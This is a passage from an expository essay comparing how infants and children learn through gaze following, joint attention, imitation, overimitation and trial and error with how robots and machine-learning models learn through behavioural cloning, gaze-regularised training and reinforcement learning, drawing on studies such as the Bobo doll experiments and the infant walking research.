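Here $Q_t$ is the current estimate, $R$ is the size of the reward, which is 1, and $p$ is the probability of getting it. The simulated baby gets the reward for looking at the same object as the adult, so $p$ is 1 for following her gaze and 0.5 for looking at random. The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.005, so each update closes half a percent of the gap between the estimate and the true value. The estimated value of following her gaze is 0.005 after one update, about 0.5 after 140, and close to 1 after 1,000. The estimated value of looking at random levels off at 0.5. The baby picks the more valuable option more often but not always, and ends up following her gaze about 75% of the time.

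Ishikawa and colleagues then added communicative signals, such as eye contact, which raised or lowered the reward the baby expected. With these signals alone, the baby learned in about 1,600 trials. It needed more than 2,000 when its alertness also varied at random, and about 1,750 when the signals made it more alert. They prefer this last version because eye contact raised ten-month-olds' heart rates in an earlier experiment.

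In all three versions, once trained, the simulated baby followed gaze whether or not the adult had made eye contact first. This might explain why the experiments on six-month-olds disagree, since eye contact could help babies learn to follow gaze but matter less once they have learned. However, Ishikawa and colleagues didn't fit the model to data from babies of different ages. The 75% is also a weak prediction, because it depends on a setting for how strongly the simulated baby favours the better option.

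The model also assumes that looking at the same thing as another person is rewarding in itself, whereas Nagai's robot needed only to find the object. A baby who enjoys sharing attention already has a social motive, so this version of the learning explanation is closer to its rival than it first appears.

Astor and colleagues argue that social motivation is the better explanation. They cite a British study in which babies of blind parents followed an adult's gaze as often as other babies did, although they had presumably learned much less from their parents' eyes. This is evidence against the idea that babies learn slowly from thousands of rewarded looks. It is weaker evidence against learning from a few dozen, since these babies probably also spend time with sighted people. However, premature babies follow gaze about as well as full-term babies born at the same time, who have had longer to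 develop since conception, so experience seems to matter.

Astor and colleagues studied 118 Swedish babies and found that those with a secure attachment to their mothers followed gaze more at six months ($r = 0.21$). Babies whose mothers had more symptoms of depression followed it less at ten months ($r = -0.31$). Both correlations are modest, and the researchers measured attachment and depression at 12 months, after the gaze following they were supposed to explain. Depression measured earlier did not correlate significantly with gaze following. A baby who rarely responds to its mother might also make her feel worse.

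### Following hands instead of eyes

Most of these experiments put a baby in front of a large, still face with few other things to look at. Yu and Smith had 17 parents and their babies, aged 11 to 15 months, wear head-mounted eye trackers during ordinary play with three toys at a time. The babies looked at their parent's face only about 12% of the time, while the parents looked at the baby's face 37% of the time. Even so, parent and baby looked at the same toy at the same moment for a third of the session.

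Parents and babies seem to have coordinated their attention through their hands. At least one of them was holding a toy 93% of the time, and people look at what they handle. When a parent's attention moved to a new toy, the baby typically joined in less than a second later. In the two seconds before they settled on a toy together, the parent was more likely than usual to be holding it. Babies also looked at the parent's face somewhat more beforehand, but never more than 27% of the time, so following gaze can explain only a small part of the coordination. A hand on a toy is also a much clearer clue to what someone is looking at than their eyes are, particularly when several toys are close together.

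Babies probably depend more on an adult's eyes when the adult looks at something out of reach, such as a bird. Watching hands could help them learn to follow eyes. A baby who sees its mother's hand close around a cup, and then notices where her eyes point, can learn what that eye position means. Yu and Smith cite a computer model that learned to recognise gaze direction in roughly this way.

This makes it harder to say when joint attention begins, because babies can share attention through hands before they are good at following eyes. Still, joint attention doesn't seem to be a stage that comes after imitation. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1998 study by Malinda Carpenter and colleagues that measured both skills. The time babies spent in joint attention with their mothers rose steadily between 9 and 12 months, and their ability to imitate actions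 on objects improved between 9 and 15 months. Babies most likely begin to follow gaze first, then develop joint attention and imitation side by side.

### Giving machines human gaze

Babies have to work out where another person is looking, but engineers have mostly skipped this problem by giving the machine a record of where a person looked, usually alongside demonstrations. If a player looks at a ladder just before she moves, the gaze data help explain the move. Zhang and colleagues report that adding a learned model of human gaze to imitation learning has greatly improved performance, including in video games.

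Robot researchers have since taken this further. *Look, Focus, Act* (2025) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations to copy a person's eye, head and arm movements together, and processes the scene in fine detail only near the point where it predicts the person would look. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, worked with models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They added a term to the usual imitation loss:

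$$L = L_{\text{action}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, S)$$

$L_{\text{action}}$ is low when the model reproduces the demonstrated movements. To calculate the other term, the program divides the image into patches. $G$ describes how a person's gaze would be spread over the patches, and $S$ describes how the model's attention is spread. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the mismatch and is zero when the two are identical. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the mismatch counts. The robot needs no gaze data after training.

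On a simulated test of picking up objects from different places, the success rate rose from 85.9% to 95.5%. More than half of that gain came from a single task, picking up an object next to a plate, where success rose from 50% to 100%. On two of the ten tasks, the model trained with gaze did worse. On a real robot, success rose by 8 to 12 percentage points on three tasks, but the robot still failed more than half the time on two of them.

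Average success across four sets of simulated tasks was 82.0% without gaze and 90.8% with a weight of $\lambda = 0.001$. The benefit almost disappeared at 0.01, and success fell to 41.6% at 10. Human gaze seems to help when it has a small influence on training, but a robot that has to match it closely may neglect the movements it is supposed to learn.

Robot datasets rarely include eye tracking, so Pani and Yang used another network to predict where a person would look, rather than recording the demonstrators' gaze. When they compared its predictions with the eye movements of people watching the simulations, the 32 most-viewed regions overlapped by 69%. It is unclear how much of the benefit depends on the gaze being human, since any signal that picked out the right object might have helped.

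### Machines that have to read a partner

General-purpose models that take images and text are a better comparison with babies, because nobody designed them to follow gaze. Those tested so far have not been very good at it. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) varied whether a person's head pointed at the object she was looking at or at a different one. The models did much worse than people, mainly because they relied on the head and neglected the eyes. Babies also depend heavily on the head at first, and learn to pay more attention to the eyes during their first year.

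This weakness probably comes from the models' training data. Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained a similar type of model specifically on gaze, and the results suggested that the design was not the obstacle. *VL4Gaze* (2025) likewise found that even large models did poorly without training on the task. But training may not close the whole gap. In *Eyes on VLM* (2026), it helped general-purpose models, but they were still much worse than specialised ones at locating exactly where someone was looking. They came much closer on social questions, such as whether two people were looking at each other.

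In joint attention, a learner has to find the right spot and also work out what the other person means by drawing attention to it. At 14 months, a child who sees an adult point at one of two boxes can infer that a hidden toy is in that box. Kovač and colleagues built a simple computer version of this task, in which an agent trained by RL looks for a hidden apple. A scripted partner waits for eye contact and then points to the correct one of two objects. The agent receives the directions in which the partner is facing and pointing as direct input, so its failures can't be due to trouble seeing them.

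The agent trained on five kinds of object, including boxes and levers, and found the apple 95.2% of the time. It also learned to open a single door with no partner present. Kovač and colleagues then gave it two doors and a partner who pointed to the correct one. The agent had followed pointing thousands of times, but it succeeded only 45.2% of the time, about as often as it would have by guessing.

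A stricter test of joint attention was too hard for the agent even during training. The partner named one of the two colours at random before making eye contact, then named the correct object's colour afterwards, so the agent had to ignore anything the partner said before eye contact. An agent trained without the random colours found the apple about 96% of the time, but with them the agent never mastered the task. Kovač and colleagues think the random colour was hard to learn to ignore because it was correct half the time.

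These failures are a reason for caution about the learning explanation of gaze following, because rewards can teach an agent to go where its partner points without teaching it that pointing is informative in general. However, five kinds of object are far fewer than a baby sees adults point at in a year, and these were small agents with no prior training. Kovač and colleagues suggest that a large language model, already trained on a lot of text about what people mean when they point, might do better with the doors.

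## What preschool children copy from adults

Three-year-olds can usually work out what an adult is trying to tell them, unlike the agents that Kovač and colleagues trained. They also copy adults in great detail, sometimes including plainly useless actions. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment with children of about this age as evidence that imitation begins early.

### The Bobo doll experiments

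In *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models*, Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) tested 72 children aged 37 to 69 months at Stanford University's nursery school. A third watched an aggressive adult, a third watched a quiet one, and a third watched nobody. Each child in the first two groups sat in a corner making pictures while the adult played in the opposite corner. The quiet adult assembled a construction toy. The aggressive adult did the same for about a minute, then attacked a large inflatable Bobo doll. The adult sat on the doll and punched its nose, hit it on the head with a mallet, threw it in the air and kicked it around the room, making remarks such as "Sock him in the nose". Bandura and colleagues chose these unusual acts because children often punch such a doll without any demonstration.

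An experimenter then took each child in all three groups to a different room, let the child start playing with some attractive toys, and said she was saving them for other children. She did this to annoy the children slightly. Finally, each child spent 20 minutes in a room with a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet and many other toys, but without the adult.

All but two of the 24 children who had seen the aggressive adult reproduced some of the distinctive acts. In the other groups, about 70% of the children scored zero for imitation. Ordinary punching of the doll was about equally common in all three groups, so the children had not simply become wilder. About a third of those who had seen the aggressive adult also repeated harmless comments, such as "He sure is a tough fella". The man who played the male adult also scored the sessions, so he sometimes knew which group a child was in. However, a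 second observer scored half the children and agreed closely with him.

This is strong evidence that preschool children learn new actions by imitation. But children this old can't show whether imitation comes before joint attention. Bandura and colleagues assumed that children imitate because adults have rewarded them for it, but the experiment didn't test this. If they were right, feedback would come before imitation, the opposite of the staged account.

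In 1965, Bandura ran an experiment that separated what children learn by watching from what they then do. *Albert Bandura*, a summary from the University of Texas at El Paso, describes it. Children saw an adult attack a doll and then receive a reward, a punishment or neither. When the children were left alone with the doll, those who had seen the punishment copied less than the others. The experimenter then offered stickers and juice for every act a child could reproduce, and the difference disappeared. The children who had seen the punishment had apparently learned just as much as the others.

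Reward therefore affected whether children performed the actions, not whether they learned them. Behavioural cloning doesn't separate learning an action from performing it, because it only adjusts how likely the policy is to take each action. A closer parallel to these children is a language model that learned from text how people insult each other, and that engineers then trained not to insult people.

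### Copying actions that do nothing

Hitting the doll was a game, so the children lost nothing by copying. A harder test is to show children a wasteful way to get something they want. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) describes a test using a box with a hole in the top and a door at the front. An adult removed a bolt from the top, poked a stick into the hole, and then opened the door and used the stick to pull out a reward. A barrier under the hole made the steps at the top useless. The box came in an opaque version and a transparent one, which let anyone watching see the stick hit the barrier.

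Horner and Whiten tested 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. Six of them started with the opaque box and typically made 59% of their pokes in the useless top hole. With the transparent box, this fell to 6%. The other six started with the transparent box and mostly ignored the top hole. They kept ignoring it with the opaque box, so they seem to have remembered what they had seen. Sixteen children aged three and four did the same task and copied the useless actions with both boxes.

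In a pilot study, children told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying her. So in the main experiment, she told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and left the room, but they still copied her. The comparison with chimpanzees is a little unfair, since the children were watching a member of their own species, but it shows that children can be less efficient than chimpanzees when both have the same information.

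Babies sometimes seem more selective than this. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* describes an early study in which 14-month-olds saw an adult turn on a light panel by touching it with her forehead, and did the same. In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király (2002) repeated this with two groups. Some babies saw a woman use her forehead while her hands were free, and others while she was holding a blanket around herself. The babies were much less likely to copy the forehead action if her hands had been busy, and usually pressed the panel by hand instead. Gergely and colleagues argued that babies consider why an adult acts as she does. Full hands explain why she used her head, but if her hands are free, she must have some other reason, so the action might be worth copying.

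Markus Paulus and colleagues later proposed a simpler explanation, that the babies copied movements they could make themselves and did not reason about the woman's situation. A baby has to lean on its hands when it bends down to touch a panel with its forehead. The woman with free hands had them on the table, so babies could make her movement, but not that of the woman with the blanket.

Even on Gergely's interpretation, these babies copied a strange action when they could see no explanation for it. The preschoolers with the transparent box had no explanation for the poking either, so the babies were not necessarily more sensible than they were.

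### Why children overimitate

Psychologists have four main explanations for overimitation. Children may wrongly believe that the useless actions help. Because adults usually have a reason for what they do, children may copy everything by default and drop the useless parts later. They may think they are learning a rule about how people do the task. Or they may want to be like the adult or to be liked.

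The best-known argument that children copy useless actions out of mistaken belief comes from Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*. They proposed that when children see an adult deliberately do something to an object, they automatically treat the action as part of how the object works. Froese and Leavens (2014), in *The direct perception hypothesis*, note that the children in this work could identify the useless actions as silly and kept copying them even after being told not to, which is hard to explain if they were only trying to please the adult.

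But a child may misunderstand a puzzle box even if its walls are transparent. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, therefore used objects that were very hard to misunderstand. In one task, an adult unclipped a plastic box, tapped the lid twice with her finger, and took out a toy duck. The experimenter asked 94 children aged five to eight to get the duck out as quickly as they could. Across this and four similar tasks, 62% of the children copied at least one useless action. Children who had watched a live adult copied an average of 2.9 out of five, compared with 1.2 for those who had watched a video.

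Marsh and colleagues asked the children how sensible or silly each action was. Relative to the useful actions, children rated the useless actions they had copied as sillier than the useless actions they had left out. We would expect the reverse if children copied useless actions because they mistakenly believed them to be useful. But the difference was only just significant, and the children gave their ratings after the task, so tapping a lid for no reason may have made them notice how silly it was. The evidence from comparing live adults with videos seems stronger, because a lid works the same way in both.

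The evidence that children treat useless actions as social rules comes mostly from what they say and expect. They protest when somebody else leaves these actions out, and some explain that they had to do it the way the adult did. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* describes an experiment in which an adult touched each bead to her forehead while making a necklace. Children copied this only if she had presented it as something that everyone there always did. However, *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz, 2025) found that coordination between two people made little difference to how much 101 children aged three to six copied them. The researchers had expected children to see an action as more of a social convention if two people performed it together, and so to copy it more.

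If children overimitate to be liked, they should do it more when the adult they are copying is watching. In a 2011 experiment by Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank, four- and five-year-olds saw one adult open a box with unnecessary steps and another open it efficiently. One adult then left, and the children overimitated only if the one who had used the unnecessary steps stayed. This is good evidence that social motives matter, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the children in Horner and Whiten's study overimitated when they were alone.

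Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tried to combine these explanations. They proposed that children first copy without thinking, and start to weigh social motives only once they realize there is another way to do the task. To test this, they had one adult tear up a colleague's drawing in front of a five-year-old, while another adult comforted the colleague. One of the two then showed the child how to get a marble out of a transparent box, but included four useless actions: clapping, pushing a lever, tapping a rod against her palm and pressing a button. After the child tried it alone, the other adult showed the efficient way, and the child tried again. A baseline group saw no demonstration.

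| Group | Useless actions on first try (out of 4) | After seeing the efficient way |
|---|---|---|
| Unkind adult wasteful, kind adult efficient (33 children) | 1.61 | 0.97 |
| Kind adult wasteful, unkind adult efficient (28 children) | 2.14 | 1.21 |
| No demonstration (28 children) | 0.60 | – |

As Schleihauf and Hoehl predicted, children copied even the adult who had torn up the drawing. They also predicted that, after seeing the efficient way, children would be more likely to keep copying the kind adult than the unkind one, but the evidence for this is weak. The second score was significantly above baseline in the kind-adult group and not in the unkind-adult group, but the two groups did not differ significantly. Copying of the kind adult fell slightly further, by 0.93 actions compared with 0.64.

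Schleihauf and Hoehl also report that children copied actions on the box much more than actions away from it, which fits the idea that children copy actions on the box automatically. But most of this difference may just reflect that children like pushing levers, since half of the baseline group pushed the lever without having seen anyone do it. On the first try, the demonstration raised the average rate for the lever and button by about 35 percentage points, from 30% to 66%, and the average rate for clapping and tapping by 27 points, from zero.

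All four explanations are probably partly right, but mistaken belief is the least convincing for children over five. Marsh and colleagues suggest it may matter more for younger children, who understand less about how things work.

Children's own trial and error also affects how much they copy. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* describes an experiment in which preschoolers first tried to open a box themselves. Children who had found it easy were less likely to copy an adult's odd way of opening it than children who had struggled because of a hidden mechanism. In the paper's own study of 210 four-year-olds in China, earlier experience with the objects again affected copying, but the adult's smiles, eye contact and warm voice had no significant effect. So preschoolers already combine two learning signals, imitation and trial and error, and seem to rely more on imitation when their own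 attempts have failed.

### Copying more with age

If exact copying were an early stage, children should do less of it as they learn to copy goals. Froese and Leavens also expect a decline, but for a different reason. They argue that people copy the details of an action when they can't see its purpose, and adults can see the purpose of more actions.

The evidence mostly shows that overimitation increases with age. According to Rizvanović and colleagues, it first appears between 18 months and three years, then increases through childhood and into adulthood. Marsh and colleagues also found more of it in older children, but only among those who watched a live adult rather than a video. This suggests that children become more sensitive to other people as they get older.

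McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, tested whether adults would copy five useless actions demonstrated on a puzzle box. Adults who saw only wasteful demonstrations copied an average of 3.7 of these actions, and it made no significant difference whether the demonstrators stayed in the room. The average was 1.0 for adults who saw one wasteful and one efficient demonstration, and 2.8 when three out of four demonstrations were wasteful.

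The experimenters then pretended the session was over and asked the last group to check whether a second box, for the next participant, had a reward in it. These adults performed almost none of the useless actions, so they clearly didn't believe the actions were necessary. McGuigan and colleagues conclude that people have an evolved tendency to conform to the majority. But the adults may have copied because they thought the experimenters wanted them to, just as the children in Horner and Whiten's pilot study thought they were supposed to copy. That would still be a social explanation, though it would tell us less about how people learn outside laboratories.

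Learning to copy goals therefore doesn't seem to replace exact copying. Adults can easily identify the goal but still copy the rest of the demonstration when the situation seems to call for it.

### What behavioural cloning copies

A machine trained by behavioural cloning overimitates by design. Its loss counts a useless tap on the lid exactly as much as opening the box. Suppose that a share $q$ of demonstrators tap the lid, and the policy gives tapping a probability $p$. The average loss for that step is

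$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. If three out of four people tap, the ideal clone taps 75% of the time. Applied to McGuigan and colleagues' experiment, this gives a simple comparison:

| Share of demonstrations that were wasteful | Useless actions by adults (out of 5) | Average for an ideal clone |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Three quarters | 2.8 | 3.75 |
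| All | 3.7 | 5 |

In every case, adults copied less than the clone would, especially when they had seen both methods equally often. They seem to use demonstrations as evidence about what to do and weigh that evidence against a preference for saving effort, which the clone lacks.

Cloning can also cause worse errors than a few wasted movements. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, since this predicts the driver's actions very well. On the road, it won't brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until it brakes. De Haan and colleagues produced the same problem in simple video games by showing the policy which action the player had just taken. This policy predicted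 the recorded actions well but played worse than one without this information.

This differs from overimitation, because a child who pokes the useless hole still gets the sticker. The policy has attached the right action to the wrong cue. More recordings of the same kind don't help much, because the light comes on in all of them. De Haan and colleagues solved the problem by training a policy that could work with different guesses about which cues mattered. They then chose between the guesses by letting the policy play and measuring its reward, or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. They had added trial and error or advice to imitation. These were small networks, and larger and more varied datasets might make such mistakes rarer, but the cloning loss doesn't distinguish the cause of an action from something that accompanies it.

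### Transmission and innovation

Some psychologists see a similar limit in language models. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik compare these models to writing, printing and libraries, which pass on what people already know. Children also learn from others, but they test their ideas against the world and revise them when they turn out to be wrong. Yiu and colleagues argue that innovation depends on this testing and revising, and that a model trained to predict text doesn't do it.

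One of their tests was to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The options included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot, which has a round bottom to trace. Children and adults mostly chose the teapot. Language models were good at identifying which objects belong together, but most of them were worse than children at finding the new use. GPT-4, then the newest model, came closer to the children than the other models did, so even in 2023 the gap depended partly on which model was tested.

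As a claim about what AI systems can do, this is out of date, because they have now produced innovations by any ordinary standard. In 2025, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. By late 2026, AI systems had also proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

Yiu and colleagues could reply that *AlphaEvolve* didn't reach its results by imitation alone. A language model proposed changes to programs, another program ran and scored them, and the best ones became the starting point for further changes. This is trial and error, with the first guesses coming from imitation. The reply seems reasonable, but it narrows a claim about language models to a claim about imitation, which is only one of their learning signals. It also supports combining signals, at least for problems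 where a computer can check the answer.

Even the narrower claim may be too strong. *Transcendence* (2024) describes a chess program that learned only by predicting the moves of weak players, but played considerably better than any of them. Weak players make different mistakes, so the move most of them would choose is often better than the move any one of them makes. The program needed no reward, only a setting that made it pick its most probable move. This works only if the mistakes differ, so a program that learned from demonstrators who all poke the useless hole would poke it too.

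## Learning to walk, and how exploration changes with age

Some skills are hard to copy, even from a perfect demonstration. A baby can watch her father walk, but she can't see which muscles he tenses to keep his balance, so she has to find that out by moving.

### Practice and falling

Researchers used to study walking mainly by coaxing babies along a straight path, although babies tend to wander off it. One researcher told Popular Science that babies might stop halfway to pick lint off the carpet. Karen Adolph and colleagues at New York University instead filmed babies aged 12 to 19 months playing freely, mostly in a room with toys, stairs and a small slide (*How Do You Learn to Walk?*, 2012). The babies averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?* (Jarrett, 2012) adds that the 151 babies averaged about 700 metres an hour, although they were moving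 for only a third of the time.

Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda (2014), in *The Costs and Benefits of Development*, use these data to compare one-year-olds who were good at crawling with others who had just begun to walk:

| Average | Experienced crawlers | New walkers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in motion | 20% | 33% |
| Steps per hour | 636 | 1,456 |
| Distance per hour | 100 m | 297 m |
| Falls per hour | 17 | 32 |

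New walkers fell almost twice as often as crawlers, but they also moved much more. The averages work out to 17 falls per 100 metres for the crawlers and 11 for the new walkers, so babies who switch from crawling to walking don't seem to fall more for the distance they cover.

Babies' walking practice is much less orderly than a training programme. *Development (of Walking)* (Adolph, Hoch and Cole, 2018) reports that 30–50% of walks last only one to three steps, 73% of paths curve, and 82% of walks include backward or sideways steps. There is good evidence that practice matters. The number of days since a baby began walking predicts her skill better than her age does. In randomised experiments, a few minutes of daily practice at upright stepping also led to earlier walking.

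But what babies learn from their mistakes in one posture may not carry over to another. Experienced crawlers judge very accurately which slopes they can get down. New walkers of the same age walked over the edge of a 50-degree slope on 75% of trials, and an experimenter had to catch them. When experimenters started new walkers on their hands and knees at the top of a steep slope, the babies stood up, walked over the edge and fell about half the time. Weeks of crawling had taught them what they could do on all fours, but they had to learn much of it again for walking.

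Adolph and colleagues also doubt that movement develops in universal stages. Some babies never crawl, and some crawl only after they can walk. When researchers observe a baby daily, a new skill often appears, disappears and comes back over days or weeks. If they observed the same baby only once a month, the skill would seem to appear suddenly. The staged account of imitation and joint attention may have a similar problem, since many of the studies behind it tested each baby only once or at wide intervals.

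### What babies could copy, and what drives them

Dupoux and colleagues use walking as an example of learning from action, and say that children don't at first try to imitate how other people move around. This is convincing for crawling, which adults rarely do, but less certain for walking, which babies see all day. They cite the playroom study for this, but it measured steps, distances and falls, which can't show whether a baby got the idea of walking from her parents.

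Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda write that nobody knows what prompts the first steps, and suggest that imitation and encouragement might contribute. They mention a family in Turkey in which several siblings still moved on their hands and feet as adults, after growing up with older siblings who did the same. This is weak evidence for imitation, since the siblings might share an inherited disorder. Perhaps babies learn from other people that walking is possible but work out how to do it themselves, which would be closer to emulation than to imitation.

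If learning to walk is trial and error, it is unclear what the reward is. Only about 40% of infants' walks end at a toy or a person, so reaching one does not seem to be the reward. The other walks are steps on the spot or end in the middle of the room with nothing within reach. Falls do not seem to act simply as punishments either, since good crawlers take up walking even though it makes them fall twice as often.

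Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda think babies persist because walking has immediate benefits. A crawling baby mostly sees the floor in front of her hands, while a walking baby can see the whole room. At 13 months, walkers carried objects 43 times an hour and crawlers 6 times. Any of these benefits could act as a reward, but comparing walkers with crawlers doesn't show that babies walk to get them. Babies may also enjoy moving for its own sake.

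We can describe almost any behaviour as seeking a reward if we choose the reward afterwards, so the idea is useful only when we specify the reward first and use it to make predictions. A single number also leaves out much of what a baby could learn from a fall. She can feel that she toppled backwards, which suggests what to change, whereas from a reward of minus one she could learn only that something went wrong. So "trial and error" seems a good description of learning to walk, while "maximising reward" is at best incomplete.

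Babies learn to walk largely by themselves, but walking also leads to more joint attention and instruction. A crawler who wants to share a toy usually holds it up and waits. A walker can carry it to her mother, who is less likely to ignore her and more likely to say what to do with it, such as "Throw the ball". Mothers respond in the same way on the rare occasions when a crawler brings them something.

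### Robots that practised on babies' paths

Babies who are experienced walkers take irregular paths as often as beginners do, which suggests that these paths aren't just a sign of poor control and that the variety may be useful. This would be hard to test on babies, because they practise far more at home than they could in a laboratory. Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Variety Wins* on simulated robots that play football.

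The robots started with a program that let them walk slowly without falling over. Training adjusted 25 of its settings, such as the maximum length of a step, over 300 rounds. A robot earned reward for moving towards a series of targets, and lost reward for falling or for overshooting when it was supposed to stop. For one team, the targets followed the recorded footsteps of 15 babies. Other teams trained on squares, circles or straight lines, and a fifth had no training. Each team then played 1,000 matches against every other team:

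| Training paths | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies' paths | 2,888 | 1,037 | 75 |
| Squares | 1,898 | 1,769 | 333 |
| Circles | 1,696 | 1,514 | 790 |
| Straight lines | 611 | 1,094 | 2,295 |
| No training | 0 | 400 | 3,600 |

The settings help explain the result. Robots that trained on straight lines had forward steps of up to 20 centimetres but sideways steps of less than 4. Those that trained on babies' paths had forward steps of up to 8 centimetres and sideways steps of up to 12, which is probably better for chasing a ball. In a second tournament, Ossmy and colleagues used paths from 75 other babies, sorted into five groups. The team that trained on paths that varied a lot in shape, direction and length, and included many stops, lost 54 of its 5,000 matches.

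This is fairly strong evidence that varied practice prepares a robot for football, but it doesn't show that babies' paths are special. Ossmy and colleagues didn't include a team that trained on random paths, which might have done just as well. The babies' course also lasted an hour, while the straight-line course lasted about 90 seconds, so the winning robots had more practice in each round as well as more variety. Ossmy and colleagues point out that robots trained on simple shapes in earlier work had stopped improving after 200 rounds, but a longer course might still have helped.

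The babies' footsteps determined only where the robots practised, and the robots did not imitate the babies. Engineers chose the reward, and the robots adjusted their own movements to earn it. A baby also has to create its own practice. In *Variations in Infants’ Physical and Social Environments Shape Spontaneous Locomotion*, Hoch, Hospodar and colleagues see this as a way motor skills differ from social and language skills, for which other people supply much of the material.

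### Learning rate and temperature

Researchers often study trial and error in older children by having them play a simple game and fitting an RL model to their choices. Most of these models have a learning rate, $\alpha$, and a temperature, $\tau$. The learning rate determines how much one result changes the estimated value of an option, as in Ishikawa's simulated baby. The temperature determines how often the player picks an option that seems worse.

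Suppose a boy can open a red box or a blue one, and his estimate of the value of each is 0.5. He opens the red box and finds a coin worth 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, his estimate for red rises by a tenth of the difference, to 0.55. With a learning rate of 0.5, it rises to 0.75. The probability that he chooses red next time is

$$p(\text{red}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q_{\text{red}}-Q_{\text{blue}})/\tau}}$$

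where $Q$ is the estimated value of each box. If he learns quickly ($\alpha = 0.5$) and has a low temperature ($\tau = 0.1$), he chooses red 92% of the time. If he learns quickly but has a higher temperature ($\tau = 0.5$), this falls to 62%. But it is also 62% if he learns slowly ($\alpha = 0.1$) and has the low temperature. Someone who saw only his next choice couldn't tell a slow learner from a fast learner who likes to explore. Researchers need many choices to separate the two, and have to assume that the model describes the boy reasonably well.

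### Exploration from age 5 to 55

Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, analysed how 281 people aged 5 to 55 played a game on an 8-by-8 grid of tiles. Each tile's reward varied somewhat around its own average, and neighbouring tiles had similar averages. Players had 25 choices in each round and could return to a tile they had already tried.

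Older players earned more. Children aged five and six rarely returned to a good tile. Instead, they kept trying new ones, usually next to the one they had just tried, and they tried more different tiles than a player choosing at random would. But the best tile they found was typically worse than the adults' best, so the extra exploration didn't help them within the game.

The model that best predicted the choices scored each tile $x$ as

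$$q(x) = m(x) + \beta\sqrt{v(x)}$$

where $m(x)$ is the expected reward, $v(x)$ is the uncertainty about it, expressed as a variance, and $\beta$ is a bonus for uncertainty. With $\beta = 0.5$, an unfamiliar tile with an expected reward of 0.4 and an uncertainty $\sqrt{v(x)}$ of 0.3 scores 0.55, so it beats a familiar tile that reliably gives 0.5. A temperature then added randomness to the choice, and another setting controlled how far a reward on one tile changed expectations about tiles nearby. The temperature fell with age until about 8 and the bonus until about 9, while generalisation to nearby tiles increased until about 13. After that, none of them clearly changed.

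Psychologists often compare growing up to simulated annealing, a way for a computer to search for a good solution. The program makes large changes at first, including some harmful ones, then becomes more selective as its "temperature" falls. Giron and colleagues applied this idea to the settings of the player's strategy, starting several search programs from the settings of the five- and six-year-olds and running them to find settings that would earn more. The changes in the best program's settings resembled the differences between younger and older children, although the two diverged at around ages 14 to 17. Adults generalised less than the program and gave uncertainty a smaller bonus, but earned about as much.

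This similarity may not mean much. The programs started with settings like the youngest children's and moved towards settings that score well, as older players had done. Many things, including height, change quickly in childhood and then level off. The study also compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grew up, and the model predicted the youngest children's choices least well. Some of these children may have had a strategy that the model couldn't represent.

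### Whether the numbers describe the child

In 2019, Kate Nussenbaum and Catherine Hartley reviewed a decade of research that fitted RL models to children's choices. Younger people fairly consistently had higher temperatures, but the findings on learning rates were much less consistent. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (Eckstein, Master and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which learning rates rose with age, fell, peaked in adolescence, dipped in adolescence or stayed the same.

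Eckstein and colleagues tested whether the games could be responsible by having 291 people aged 8 to 30 play three of them in one session. In one, players used sometimes misleading feedback to learn which of two flowers each butterfly preferred. In another, they looked for coins in two boxes, and the coins switched boxes without warning. In the third, they learned which button went with each picture, and the feedback was always correct. The average learning rate after a good result was 0.22 for the butterflies, 0.77 for the boxes and 0.07 for the buttons. The choice of game affected the estimates more than differences between people did.

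Learning rates after a bad result rose with age in the button game, but in the box game they fell until about 13 to 15 and then rose. This makes some sense, because a wrong button always meant the player should switch buttons, while the correct box was empty a quarter of the time. Older players may have been better at adjusting to each game. Eckstein and colleagues also simulated players who had the same settings in all three games, and their method recovered the similarities, so poor measurement can't explain all of the mismatch.

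Temperature was more consistent across the games. It fell with age in all three, and people with a high temperature in one game often had a high one in another if the games were similar enough. But temperature reflects any choice the model can't explain. In these data, high temperatures were associated with missed turns and slow responses, so a child who seems to explore a lot may just be bored.

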